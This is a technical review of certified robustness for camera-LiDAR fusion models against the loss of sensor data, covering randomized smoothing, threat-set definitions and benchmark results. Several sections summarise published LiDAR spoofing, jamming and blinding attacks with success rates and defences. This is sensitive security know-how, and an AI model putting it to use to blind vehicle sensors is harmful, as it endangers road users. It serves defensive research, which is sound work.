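# Certified robustness of multi-sensor models against the removal of a sensor stream

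## Background: fused models, missing inputs and certificates

A multi-sensor model uses machine learning to combine data from several kinds of sensor, such as cameras, laser scanners, radar or microphones, into one prediction. Certified robustness against removal is a mathematical guarantee that this prediction stays the same when an attacker deletes sensor data up to a stated limit. Published certificates address the deletion of parts of a stream, but as of late 2026 none appears to target the loss of a whole stream. Any guarantee about a missing sensor therefore depends on how far existing methods can be extended.

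Suppose a car has one camera and one LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a point cloud (a set of points in three-dimensional space). Each sensor supplies one modality, or sensor stream. A fused model takes in both and makes a single prediction. Real driving systems draw boxes around objects, but for simplicity the model here assigns the scene ahead to one of eight classes, such as "clear road" or "pedestrian".

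Engineers fuse sensors because each has weaknesses. Cameras struggle in low light, while LiDAR works in the dark but suffers in heavy rain or fog (Wei, Qin and colleagues, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, 2025). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes complementarity, where sensors observe different aspects of the world, from redundancy, where they observe the same quantity and one can replace another that drops out. A certificate against removal can rely only on redundancy. If only the camera can tell a red traffic light from a green one, no method will reliably recover the light's colour without it.

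### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Fused models differ in where they combine the sensor streams. Wei and colleagues describe the options with three operations: an encoder E, which turns data into features (the network's internal numerical description of the data), a combining step G, and a final stage H, which turns features into a prediction. C denotes the camera data and L the LiDAR data.

Early fusion, H(E(G(C, L))), combines the raw data first. A well-known method, PointPainting, labels each camera pixel with the kind of object it probably belongs to and then projects these labels onto the LiDAR points. Some researchers place it between early and mid-level fusion because the labels are already processed data. Its output is geometrically precise, but the method requires close calibration between the sensors. It also can't use the camera's information without LiDAR points to attach the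 labels to.

In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own encoder, and the model merges the resulting features: H(G(E(C), E(L))). Many driving systems do this on a bird's-eye-view grid, a shared map of the ground around the car. Wei and colleagues call this the most widely used approach, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also finds that most recent camera-radar models use it. Everything after the merge depends on both streams, so the effect of losing one is hard to predict from the design alone.

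Late fusion runs a complete model per sensor and merges only the predictions, which can be written as G(H(E(C)), H(E(L))). According to *DecoratingFusion* (2025), such systems can still operate with a single modality, but their fusion is the coarsest and they often perform poorly. If the camera model misses a faint pedestrian, the merging step can do little to recover the evidence. Late fusion alone also does not guarantee robustness to a missing sensor, since a rule that keeps only objects that both models report will return nothing when one model outputs nothing.

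### What the model receives from a silent sensor

A neural network computes on arrays of numbers, so when the LiDAR sends no data, the software must pass the network a substitute, called the null input. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, use an empty point cloud for a dead LiDAR and zero-filled images for a dead camera when they train with modality dropout, which randomly withholds whole modalities. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, represent the missing modality with a formal null symbol and name three ways to implement it: a masking token, which is a reserved code that marks the gap; a feature stream set to zero; or a learned null embedding, which is a vector the network learns in training to represent missing input.

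These choices have different effects. An all-zero image still passes through the camera's encoder, which generally turns it into non-zero features, whereas zeroing the features bypasses the encoder. An all-zero image is also a valid picture of darkness, so the network cannot distinguish a dead camera from an unlit tunnel from that image alone.

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) removed this ambiguity for greyscale images by storing each pixel as two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s. White becomes (1, 0), black (0, 1) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5). The two numbers sum to one for every pixel that is present, while a missing pixel is stored as (0, 0). In their tests, replacing missing pixels with the average brightness of the training images worked almost as well, lowering accuracy on handwritten digits only from 96.7% to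 96.3%. They explain that this average grey is rare in real images, so missing pixels remain recognisable.

In mid-level fusion, a null input can also disturb the healthy stream. The layers after the merge were trained on features from two working sensors. If the LiDAR half drops to zero, the combined features differ from the training data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that unreliable values then spread into later layers. Anyone who issues a certificate therefore has to state which null input it assumes, because a proof about zero-filled images does not apply to a car whose software repeats the last good frame.

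### Accuracy, certificates and broken defences

Clean accuracy is the share of undamaged test inputs that a model predicts correctly. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within a stated budget changes the prediction. The certificate's radius is the largest budget it covers. The natural way to measure the budget of a removal attack is to count the LiDAR points, pixels or whole sensors removed.

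Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model predicts correctly and for which the certificate reaches a given radius. It requires correctness because a prediction can be provably stable and still wrong. Suppose we test the car's model on five scenes. It gets one wrong, and the certificates for the other four cover the removal of 0, 10, 10 and 40 LiDAR points. Clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 60% at a radius of 10 points, 20% at 40 points, and zero beyond that.

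*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact certification methods, which determine whether a successful attack exists, from conservative ones. A conservative method may fail to certify an input even though no attack on it would succeed, so a missing certificate does not prove that the model is vulnerable.

The alternative to a certificate is an empirical defence, one that has held up against the attacks its designers tried. Such defences have a poor record. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against them that researchers had shown to be ineffective by 2025. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two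 of the larger rounds of attacks. In one, attackers circumvented seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Those seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hid the signal that standard attacks follow to find a damaging change but did not remove the damaging changes. In the other round, attackers broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020.

Finding such breaks also requires less and less specialist skill. In early 2025, the best language-model agent that Carlini and colleagues tested defeated 21% of real-world defence implementations on its own, and newer models have since replaced the ones in that test.

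A certificate guarantees that no attack within its budget will succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing outside that budget. Proof that a prediction survives the loss of any 10 LiDAR points does not show that it survives the loss of 11, and a proof about deleted points may not apply to false ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* criticizes randomized smoothing, the most scalable family of certificates, because its certified radii are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice and because it requires heavy computation.

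### The smoothed model, step by step

Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary model, called the base model, on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote over its predictions. The robustness proof requires no knowledge of the base model's inner workings, so the method applies to networks of any size or fusion type.

The procedure starts from one input, such as the camera image and point cloud of a street with a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies. Cohen and colleagues added random noise to every pixel. For removal attacks, it suits the threat better to keep a small random sample of the elements and delete the rest. The base model casts one vote per copy by classifying it, and the smoothed model predicts the class with the most votes. If the leading classes are too close to separate statistically, the procedure abstains. Since the base model classifies only damaged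 copies, its developers normally train it on damaged copies too.

The proof depends on the true vote share, the probability that a fresh random copy would produce a given class, but the observed votes are only a sample. A confidence interval published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 gives a conservative bound on the true share. For example, if all of 100 copies are classified as "pedestrian", the true share p could still be below 100%. The probability of 100 unanimous votes is p¹⁰⁰, and the lower bound is the value of p at which this probability equals the permitted error level.

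Let the total error level be 0.001. The procedure has to bound the shares of all eight classes at once, so it divides the error equally among them: 0.001 / 8 = 0.000125. The equation p¹⁰⁰ = 0.000125 then gives

p = 0.000125^(1/100) ≈ 0.914.

The winner's true share is at least 0.914, and the other seven classes together have at most 0.086. The vote gap, which is the winner's share minus the runner-up's, is therefore at least 0.828. The sample size and error level are the ones *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses for a certificate covering several modalities.

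More copies tighten the bound, which rises to about 0.991 with 1,000 unanimous votes. Cohen and colleagues used a first batch of 100 copies to pick the likely winner and a fresh batch of 100,000 to bound its share. They bounded only that one class, so they did not have to divide the error level. In 2019, certifying one photograph from the large ImageNet collection this way took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate. At an error level of 0.001, there is also up to one chance in a thousand that an unlucky draw of copies yields a guarantee that does not hold.

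If an attacker blanks a few elements of the input, any random copy that contains none of those elements stays the same, and so does the base model's vote on it. The overlap, ρ, is the probability of drawing such a copy, so no class's vote share can rise or fall by more than 1 − ρ. A winner with a share of at least 0.914 keeps its majority as long as the shift stays below 0.414, so the overlap must exceed 0.586. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies therefore cannot certify an attack that touches more than about 41% of them.

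Such bounds rest on a worst-case argument named after the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The certifier knows only the model's vote shares, so the proof must hold for every base model with the same shares. The lemma identifies the worst such model, whose votes for the winner fall, as far as possible, on the copies that the attack makes rarest. If the attack cannot change the winner for this hypothetical model, it cannot change it for the real one. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still builds on the same lemma. The argument makes the certificate safe but pessimistic, because a real network's votes are rarely arranged as badly as the hypothetical model's.

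### Randomized ablation

Certificates based on random deletion were first developed for a single modality. Levine and Feizi's method, randomized ablation, keeps k randomly chosen pixels of an image and replaces the rest with a null symbol. It classifies many such copies and takes a vote. If the attacker changes r of the image's d pixels, the overlap is the fraction of possible k-pixel choices that include none of the changed pixels, C(d − r, k) / C(d, k). The argument allows the attacker to give those r pixels any value, including blank, so it also covers removal.

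In their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the smoothed model classified 96.7% of the test images correctly with only 45 pixels left in every copy, and the median certificate covered 8 pixels. For 8 changed pixels, the formula gives an overlap of about 0.622, so an attack can shift the vote by at most 0.378. An image is therefore certified against 8 changed pixels when the lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote exceeds 0.878. The strongest attack they ran needed a median of 31 pixels to succeed, so the true limit for a typical image lies somewhere between 8 and 31 pixels.

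The null symbol contributed a lot to this result. A rival method from the same year filled the deleted pixels with random values, so the base model could not tell real data from filler. Its median certificate on the same digits covered 4 pixels. Levine and Feizi calculated that, under simplified assumptions, their blanked copies of large colour images preserve more than twice as much information about the original as randomly filled copies.

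Researchers have since applied smoothing to several modalities at once. Delattre and colleagues review these efforts and add a certificate against attackers who alter words and image pixels together. The budgets in that work limit how many elements an attacker may change, or how strongly, but none is defined by the number of missing sensors.

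## How an attacker removes sensor data, and how to state the threat

Most of the evidence that attackers can remove sensor data comes from LiDAR. A LiDAR has to accept light from outside, so an attacker at the roadside can interfere with it without touching the car or its software. The attacks differ in how much data they remove and in what they leave behind, and a certificate has to match them in both respects.

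### Removal attacks on LiDAR

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that deletes objects from a LiDAR point cloud before any neural network processes it. The attacker creates false echoes that seem to come from right beside the sensor. These displace the weaker genuine echoes, and the sensor or the driving software then discards the false ones as too close to be useful. In a test on a car driving at about 5 km/h, starting 5 m from a traffic cone, the attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7%. The test showed that the attack is feasible on a moving car, but did not show that it works at road speed.

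They then simulated the same removal on recorded street scenes containing 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. In three camera-LiDAR fusion models, detection rates fell by 43 to 76 percentage points, although the camera images were intact. One of the three, from the open-source driving software Autoware, confirms an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half. Its detection rate for pedestrians fell from 63% to zero, as expected for late fusion that requires matching detections from both sensors.

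Cao and colleagues also proposed two ways to detect the attack. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it, so Fake Shadow Detection searches for shadows that don't match any detected object. It caught 91.2% of attacks and raised no alarm on 82.5% of clean scenes. The simpler azimuth-based method looks for gaps of more than 1° in the horizontal directions from which points arrive. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and raised no alarm on 99.98% of about 7,480 clean scenes.

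A LiDAR that scans ten times a second would set off nearly two false alarms per second at a true negative rate of 82.5%, but only about one every eight minutes at 99.98%.

### Newer LiDARs

The attacker must know precisely when the LiDAR will fire its next pulse. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine LiDAR models and found that the attack works only on the first generation. Newer models fire at slightly random times or give their pulses a "fingerprint", a pattern that lets the sensor recognise its own light.

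The same researchers then found a jamming attack that needs no such knowledge, because it floods the receiver with false pulses. On three newer LiDARs with random timing, it removed between 25% and 91% of the points in the affected area. The one fingerprinted model in the removal tests lost only 2.1% of its points, and the attack never caused a collision in simulated drives using that sensor.

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame that protection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their adaptive version of the attack removed at least 96% of the points in a region 20° wide from two fingerprinted LiDARs. In tests on a car driving at 60 km/h, ordinary jamming of a LiDAR without fingerprinting hid a pedestrian with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m away, its braking distance at that speed.

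The adaptive attack on a fingerprinted LiDAR succeeded every time beyond 40 m, but only half the time between 20 and 30 m. This drop is weak evidence for the defence, because at that range the object detector missed the pedestrian about half the time without any attack.

In a separate test at up to 5 km/h, a car controlled by Autoware drove into an inflatable mock car during the attack. Without the attack, it had stopped 7 m short. The test used a first-generation LiDAR.

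Work from 2026 treats the problem as unsolved. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks still work against timing fingerprints, and proposes a sensor chip that varies its pulses unpredictably from shot to shot. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes jammed point clouds as nearly random noise and tries to recover the scene from the raw light signal. In *ATLAS* (2026), Zhang, Panse and colleagues ran simulations on real driving data and found that clearing a 20° sector hid the target from nearly all of nine recent detectors, including one that also used cameras.

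Most of these attacks remove only part of a sensor's data. A rotating LiDAR with a full-circle view loses one sector. But some newer LiDARs have a much narrower view, so jamming can come close to removing the whole stream. The survey *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) reports that two of the models that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues jammed cover only 82° and 70° horizontally. The measured attack spanned the full width of both views and removed about 80% and 91% of the points, respectively.

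### Cameras, radars and data links

An attacker can also disrupt a LiDAR without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate electromagnetic interference can make the sensor malfunction. Light-absorbing cloth works without electronics. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered roadside objects with it, and the LiDAR recorded almost no points from the covered areas.

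Cao and colleagues also list earlier spoofing and jamming attacks on cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, including work that Yan, Xu and Liu presented at the DEF CON security conference in 2016. An attacker can also target the connection between a sensor and the computer. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describes a 2024 attack that intercepts camera data before it reaches the operating system. It was designed to alter the images, but an attacker in that position could presumably withhold them too, which would have the same effect as cutting the cable.

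According to Guesmi and Shafique, the core assumption of sensor fusion is that at least one sensor will provide reliable data under most conditions. An attacker may be able to break that assumption. Cao and colleagues attacked only one LiDAR, but Sato and colleagues argue in their 2025 study that running several attack systems at once would not be technically difficult. A certifier who assumes that an attacker can remove at most one sensor therefore has to justify that limit for the particular vehicle.

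### The threat as a set of inputs

A certificate needs an exact description of every input that an attacker could cause. Take the car with a camera image C and a point cloud L. Both can be treated as sets: C contains pixels, each with a position and a colour, and L contains points. Deleting a pixel leaves a null symbol in its place. If the attacker may delete up to r_C pixels and r_L points, partial removal allows the inputs

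P(r_C, r_L) = {(C′, L′) : C′ ⊆ C, L′ ⊆ L, |C \ C′| ≤ r_C, |L \ L′| ≤ r_L}.

C′ and L′ are what remains of C and L after the attack. The symbol ⊆ means that they contain only original elements, and |L \ L′| is the number of deleted points. A certificate has to cover every input in P, but P is usually far too large to check directly. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to delete exactly 10 points from a cloud of 1,000.

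For whole-stream removal, the budget of each modality is either 0 or 1. If both sensors are exposed but the attacker can cut only one at a time, the set is

W = {(C, L), (∅_C, L), (C, ∅_L)},

where ∅_C and ∅_L are the null inputs for the camera and the LiDAR. The limit on the total matters, because without it W would also contain (∅_C, ∅_L), which leaves the model nothing to base a prediction on. If only the LiDAR is exposed, the set shrinks to (C, L) and (C, ∅_L).

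Formally, whole-stream removal is partial removal with a budget as large as the point cloud, provided that the null input is an empty cloud. In practice, the two differ greatly in scale. Cao and colleagues calculate that their 16-beam LiDAR records 80 points per degree of horizontal view, so a full turn contains up to 28,800. On that sensor, a certificate for 10 deleted points would cover the loss of an eighth of a degree, and covering the loss of a 10° sector would take a radius of 800 points.

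A budget of 800 points also covers deletions scattered all over the scene, which a roadside laser cannot produce. The certifier can describe the attack more tightly. In the ATLAS simulations, Zhang and colleagues define the attacked region as all points whose direction lies within a set horizontal and vertical angle of the target, and then remove 90% to 100% of the points in it. Ignoring the vertical limit, a certifier could use the set

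S(α) = {(C, L′) : L′ ⊆ L, and all deleted points lie in one sector of width α}.

This set is smaller than P with the corresponding point budget, so it should be easier to certify, but the proof depends on the attacker having only one laser, or at least one direction. The set is still large because real attacks leave some points behind, and every pattern of leftover points is a different input. If an attack always cleared a 10° sector completely, there would be only 1,800 sectors at steps of 0.2°, few enough to test each one.

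### Removal and replacement

Neither P nor S allows the attacker to add anything. Replacement does, and it takes a second budget, a_L, for false points:

Q(r_L, a_L) = {(C, L′) : |L \ L′| ≤ r_L, |L′ \ L| ≤ a_L}.

The same definition works for pixels. Moving a point counts as one deletion and one addition. Setting a_L to zero gives pure removal again.

By this definition, some "removal attacks" are replacements. The method of Cao and colleagues deletes the false echoes along with the real ones, which leaves a gap in the model's input, and absorbing cloth has a similar effect. Jamming instead moves many of the original points to random distances along the same laser beams. In the mathematical model that Sato and colleagues fitted to their 2023 measurements, a jammed point disappears only if its new position is too close or too far for the sensor to report. Because jamming adds false points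 to the cloud as well as hiding the object, a proof for P does not cover it, however large r_L is.

The azimuth-based detector would probably miss it too, since the scattered points fill the directions it checks for a gap. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues point out that the random pattern resembles salt-and-pepper noise and rarely occurs in normal scans, so software may be able to detect the attack by looking for that pattern.

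### Noticed and unnoticed removal

If the software detects that the LiDAR has failed, it can discard whatever the sensor still sends and either pass the model a null input that the engineers chose in advance or switch to a model trained for the camera alone. The set W then needs only one ∅_L, whose value the certifier knows.

If the failure goes undetected, the hardware and the attacker determine what the model receives. The certifier then needs a set N_L of everything the failed LiDAR might deliver, rather than one null input, and W must include (C, n) for every n in N_L. N_L could contain an empty point cloud and, if the software keeps repeating it, the last good scan. For the camera, N_C could contain a black image, an overexposed white one and a frozen frame.

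These inputs lead to different errors. An empty cloud contains no evidence of a pedestrian, but it is unusual enough that a model can learn to recognise it. A frozen scan looks normal but is out of date. At 60 km/h, a car travels almost 17 m in one second, which is most of its braking distance, and a scan frozen for that second will not show a pedestrian who has stepped onto the road in the meantime. The frozen scan also contains points that are not in the current scan, so it too falls outside P, and a certificate covers it only if N_L includes it.

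Jamming noise is harder to certify against, because nobody can list all the random point clouds that might result. But if software detects that the LiDAR is jammed, it can discard the whole stream, and the certifier can then treat the attack as noticed whole-stream removal. Sato and colleagues urge car makers to add such availability checks, along with fail-safe responses like slowing down. Lao and colleagues suggest comparing the sensors, because something may be wrong if the camera shows an object where the LiDAR data has a void.

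The resulting guarantee holds only when the detector catches the attack. Fake Shadow Detection missed 8.8% of attacks, and in those cases the model would still have received the damaged cloud. False alarms are also a problem because each one makes the car discard a healthy sensor. An attacker could even trigger the alarm on purpose, removing a few degrees of the view to make the car discard its entire LiDAR stream. A certificate for whole-stream removal is therefore even more necessary for a system that relies on detection.

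### Why random failure is a poor test

Engineers often test a fused model by withholding sensors or data at random and measuring its average accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 90% of scenes correctly without the camera and 60% without the LiDAR. If each sensor fails equally often, its average accuracy is 75%. An attacker who always cuts the LiDAR lowers it to 60%. If the attacker instead picks the more damaging sensor for each scene, the model is correct only on scenes it classifies correctly in both cases, which can be as few as 50%.

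A low average reveals a weakness, but a model with a high average can still fail against an attacker, because the average includes harmless losses of sensor data that an attacker would never choose.

The gap is wider for partial removal. In one indoor test, Cao and colleagues removed all of the roughly 100 points on a traffic cone 3 m away by attacking a sector 6° wide, or 1.7% of a full turn. Removing 1.7% of all points at random would take fewer than two points from the cone on average. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found detectors that still recognised a vehicle every time when random thinning left only 10 of its points. Such a detector would do very well in a random-dropout test, but it would receive no points from the vehicle if an attacker cleared the sector containing it.

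Lao and colleagues compared hiding chosen parts of the sensor data with hiding random parts. They attacked three models that work out a car's movement by aligning successive LiDAR scans, and hid the regions that contributed most to the alignment, the regions that contributed least, or random regions. Hiding the most important regions did the most damage overall. For one model, GeoTransformer, the share of scans aligned within tight limits fell from 94.4% to 78.9% in the strongest attacks. But another, HRegNet, improved when they hid its least important regions.

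A physical test used a pair of scans chosen because it was easy to disrupt. Covering one region raised GeoTransformer's position error from 0.13 m to 5.95 m. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) builds on the same idea, guiding its attack with a score for how vulnerable a LiDAR-based positioning system is to false signals.

Timing matters as much as location. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h with a first-generation LiDAR. The car avoided a collision in all ten trials when the attack began 10 m from the obstacle, but crashed every time when it began at 18 m or more. Zhang and colleagues found that timing also matters for detectors that combine several scans. With one four-scan detector, attacking only the current scan hid about 47% of targets, while attacking only the three previous scans hid about 15%.

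Randomized smoothing also deletes data at random, but the defender deletes it, and the proof holds even for the worst removal in the threat set.

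## What the loss of one sensor does to a fused model

Most detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data find almost no objects without the LiDAR stream, even if the cameras still work. Losing the cameras does much less harm. The difference has several causes, and better training can remove some of them.

### How detectors are scored

Most of the tests use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from a car with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. The models draw boxes around objects and give each box a confidence value. A box counts as correct if, seen from above, it lies within a set distance of a real object of the same class.

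The main score is mean average precision (mAP). Suppose the test data contains four pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes. In order of confidence, the first two are correct, the third is false and the fourth is correct. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three correct boxes. The missed pedestrian counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

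The nuScenes version follows the same idea but differs in detail. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an average over ten object classes and four distance limits from 0.5 m to 4 m. Researchers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

### The measured damage

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the fusion method Grace-BEV, tested seven existing fusion detectors after replacing either the LiDAR input with an empty point cloud or the camera input with six all-zero images. BEVFusion-MIT, a mid-level fusion model, scored 66.9 mAP with both sensors, 56.2 without the cameras and 0.0 without the LiDAR. The other six scored 57.3 to 62.4 mAP without the cameras and at most 0.1 without the LiDAR.

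Other groups found the same collapse. Park and colleagues measured between 0.0 and 0.2 mAP for six ordinary fusion detectors without LiDAR. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) had already reported that all three fusion models scored zero without LiDAR points on both nuScenes and Waymo, a second driving dataset.

Losing part of a sensor's view also lowers accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the LiDAR to a 120° sector, BEVFusion-MIT dropped to 20.2 mAP, 30% of its normal score, although its cameras still covered the full circle. This is roughly what one would expect of a detector that finds objects only where it has LiDAR points, since the sector covers one third of the full view.

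A frozen LiDAR scan is hardly better than an empty one. In the 2022 benchmark, replacing half of the LiDAR frames with older data cut the score of one fusion model, TransFusion, from 66.9 to 33.4 mAP, while freezing half of the camera frames lowered it by only one point. Scores fell roughly in proportion to the share of frozen LiDAR frames, which suggests that those frames produced few correct detections.

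### Lost information and damage from fusion

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no model can use data it does not receive. To separate the avoidable part, Sui and colleagues compare the damaged model with a second model that never had the missing modality. Let P be a model's score. They define two gaps:

Δ_miss = P(fused model, all inputs) − P(fused model, one input missing)

Δ_uni = P(single-modality model) − P(fused model, one input missing)

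Δ_miss is the total performance loss when a modality is missing. Δ_uni is the part of that loss that a model built for the remaining modality would have avoided. The difference, Δ_miss − Δ_uni, is the performance that the missing data contributed.

Their definitions also apply to the driving results. Zhang and colleagues trained a camera-only detector that reached 32.6 mAP. When BEVFusion-MIT loses its LiDAR, Δ_miss is 66.9 and Δ_uni is 32.6, so about half of the loss was avoidable. When it loses its cameras, Δ_miss is 10.7. CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, reaches 56.3 mAP, which gives a Δ_uni of only 0.1, so nearly all of that loss reflects missing information. This second split is approximate because CenterPoint has a different design from BEVFusion-MIT.

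The 2022 benchmark paper proposes that a fused model that loses one sensor should perform no worse than a model built for the other sensor alone, which amounts to a Δ_uni of zero or less. If a fused model doesn't meet this standard, the paper argues, engineers should use late fusion.

Many fused models outside driving fail that standard too. Sui and colleagues trained models on text and images, then removed the images and measured the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. In 26 of 27 combinations of architecture and dataset, the fused model with both inputs scored highest, followed by a text-only model and then the fused model without its images. Δ_miss averaged 4.74 points but ranged from 0.08 to 20.29.

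### Why one modality dominates

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on the training data. LiDAR measures positions directly, so a detector can eliminate most of its errors using LiDAR features alone, which leaves little error to train the camera features. Researchers call this modality dominance. In TransFusion, a clear example, adding cameras improved the overall nuScenes score by only 1.5 points, which also explains why the model lost so little when the cameras failed.

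A modality other than LiDAR can also dominate a fused model. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) describes a diagnostic model for truck engines that combines text, sensor readings and fault codes. The paper reports that simple fusion did not consistently beat text alone, because the model came to rely on the strongest modality and treated the others as noise.

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, found a similar effect in a model that assigns films to genres from posters and plot summaries. When trained on both inputs but tested with only 30% of the summaries, it scored 31.2, while a model trained on posters alone scored 35.0. They also compared early and late fusion, which combine the inputs in the first and last layers of the network. With most of the text missing, early fusion worked better on two datasets and late fusion on a third.

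Some camera-LiDAR models also depend on LiDAR points to place image features on the bird's-eye-view grid, because a pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance. Without those points, the model may have a clear image of a pedestrian and still be unable to place the pedestrian on the road.

Grace-BEV has two pathways for image features, so Zhang and colleagues could test each one with the LiDAR missing. One pathway uses LiDAR geometry to place the features, and the other estimates distance from the images alone. The trained detector scored 0.0 mAP when they forced it to use the LiDAR-guided pathway and 31.6 when they forced it to use the independent one. The images and the network's weights were identical in both runs.

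The zero-filled LiDAR features also disturb the layers after the merge. Grace-BEV counters this with a gate, a small network that reduces the weight of unreliable features. Zhang and colleagues tested the gate and the router, which mixes the two image pathways, on a model trained with modality dropout. Without LiDAR, the model scored 12.1 mAP with neither component, 15.5 with the gate, 28.5 with the router and 32.8 with both. In this detector, a usable image pathway helped more than filtering the empty features.

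### Where the damage sits in the network

Sui and colleagues looked for a more general explanation in the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. A standard factorisation, W = UΣVᵀ, ranks the directions in the input by how strongly the layer responds to them, and the first k columns of V contain the strongest ones. The researchers compared these columns in a text-image model, V_TI, with those of a matching text-only model, V_T. The angles between the two sets are

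θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(V_TIᵀ V_T),

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. An angle of zero means that both layers respond most strongly to the same direction. A large angle means that training with images has turned the layer towards different features.

Across the 27 combinations, the average angle in layers where text and image features interact correlated closely with the loss from missing images (r = 0.91, adjusted for scale differences between model families). In the model with the largest loss, the average angle was 16° in one such layer but only about 2° in the final classifier, so the problem arose where the modalities interact, well before the final decision.

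Two repairs to that worst model provide stronger evidence that the rotation causes the damage, which a correlation alone can't show. Turning the main input directions of a single layer back towards the text-only model recovered 8.06 of the 20.29 lost points and lowered performance with both inputs by 0.11 points. Retraining the whole model on complete and image-free examples recovered 13.57 points and lowered performance with both inputs by 0.94. The repaired models received no more information in the test than the damaged one, so about two thirds of the loss came from how the model had been trained.

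The single-layer repair works best when the dependence is concentrated in one place. On BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model, it gained only 0.01 points, while retraining gained 4.41. The models tested are text-image classifiers, and nobody appears to have measured the same angles in a LiDAR detector.

### Cameras and radar

Most camera-LiDAR models rely more on the LiDAR than on the camera, but camera-radar models rely more on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* reports tests on five camera-radar models, two for object detection and three for estimating distances. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the mAP of the detector CRN only from 0.575 to 0.559.

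Strong Gaussian blur on the front camera did far more damage, reducing CRN's mAP from 0.473 to 0.353. The radar and camera tests have different starting values, so only the relative drops are comparable, at about 3% for the radar and 25% for the camera. Five different kinds of blur, at full strength, all left CRN at 0.353 or 0.354, so the front image had probably become useless to it.

The distance models reacted even more strongly. In one, the average error increased fivefold under strong Gaussian blur but by less than 3% when 70% of the radar points were missing.

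The researchers attribute the difference to each sensor's role. The radar in nuScenes produces few points, while the images are dense. Many detectors first propose objects from the camera data, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They also give doubtful points low weights, so the radar data often had little influence even before it was lost.

No experiment in this comparison removed the whole radar stream or blanked the cameras, so the figures do not show what whole-stream removal would do. They do show that an attacker can't pick a target by sensor type alone, because the most damaging target is whichever modality the model depends on, and that varies between designs.

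### What modality dropout repairs

The simplest repair is modality dropout, which forces the network to make predictions from each sensor alone during part of its training. Zhang and colleagues trained with both sensors half of the time, only the camera a quarter of the time and only the LiDAR in the remaining quarter. Their mAP measurements include detectors with several kinds of protection:

| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
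|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT, standard training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, plain modality dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |

Plain dropout improved on the standard BEVFusion-MIT model only when the entire LiDAR stream was missing, raising the score by 12.1 points. It lowered the score by 10.8 points on undamaged inputs, by 12.1 points without the cameras, and from 20.2 to 11.8 with the LiDAR limited to 120°.

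Dropout may not always lower the score this much. CMT, a 2023 detector whose single decoder uses camera and LiDAR features together, also trains with missing modalities and scores 69.7 with both sensors. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) used a dropout rate of 15% and reached 74.9 mAP on undamaged inputs. It kept 67.3% of that score without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras, or about 50 and 64 mAP. The paper does not report results for the same model without dropout, so the exact effect of dropout is unknown, but it did not prevent a high score.

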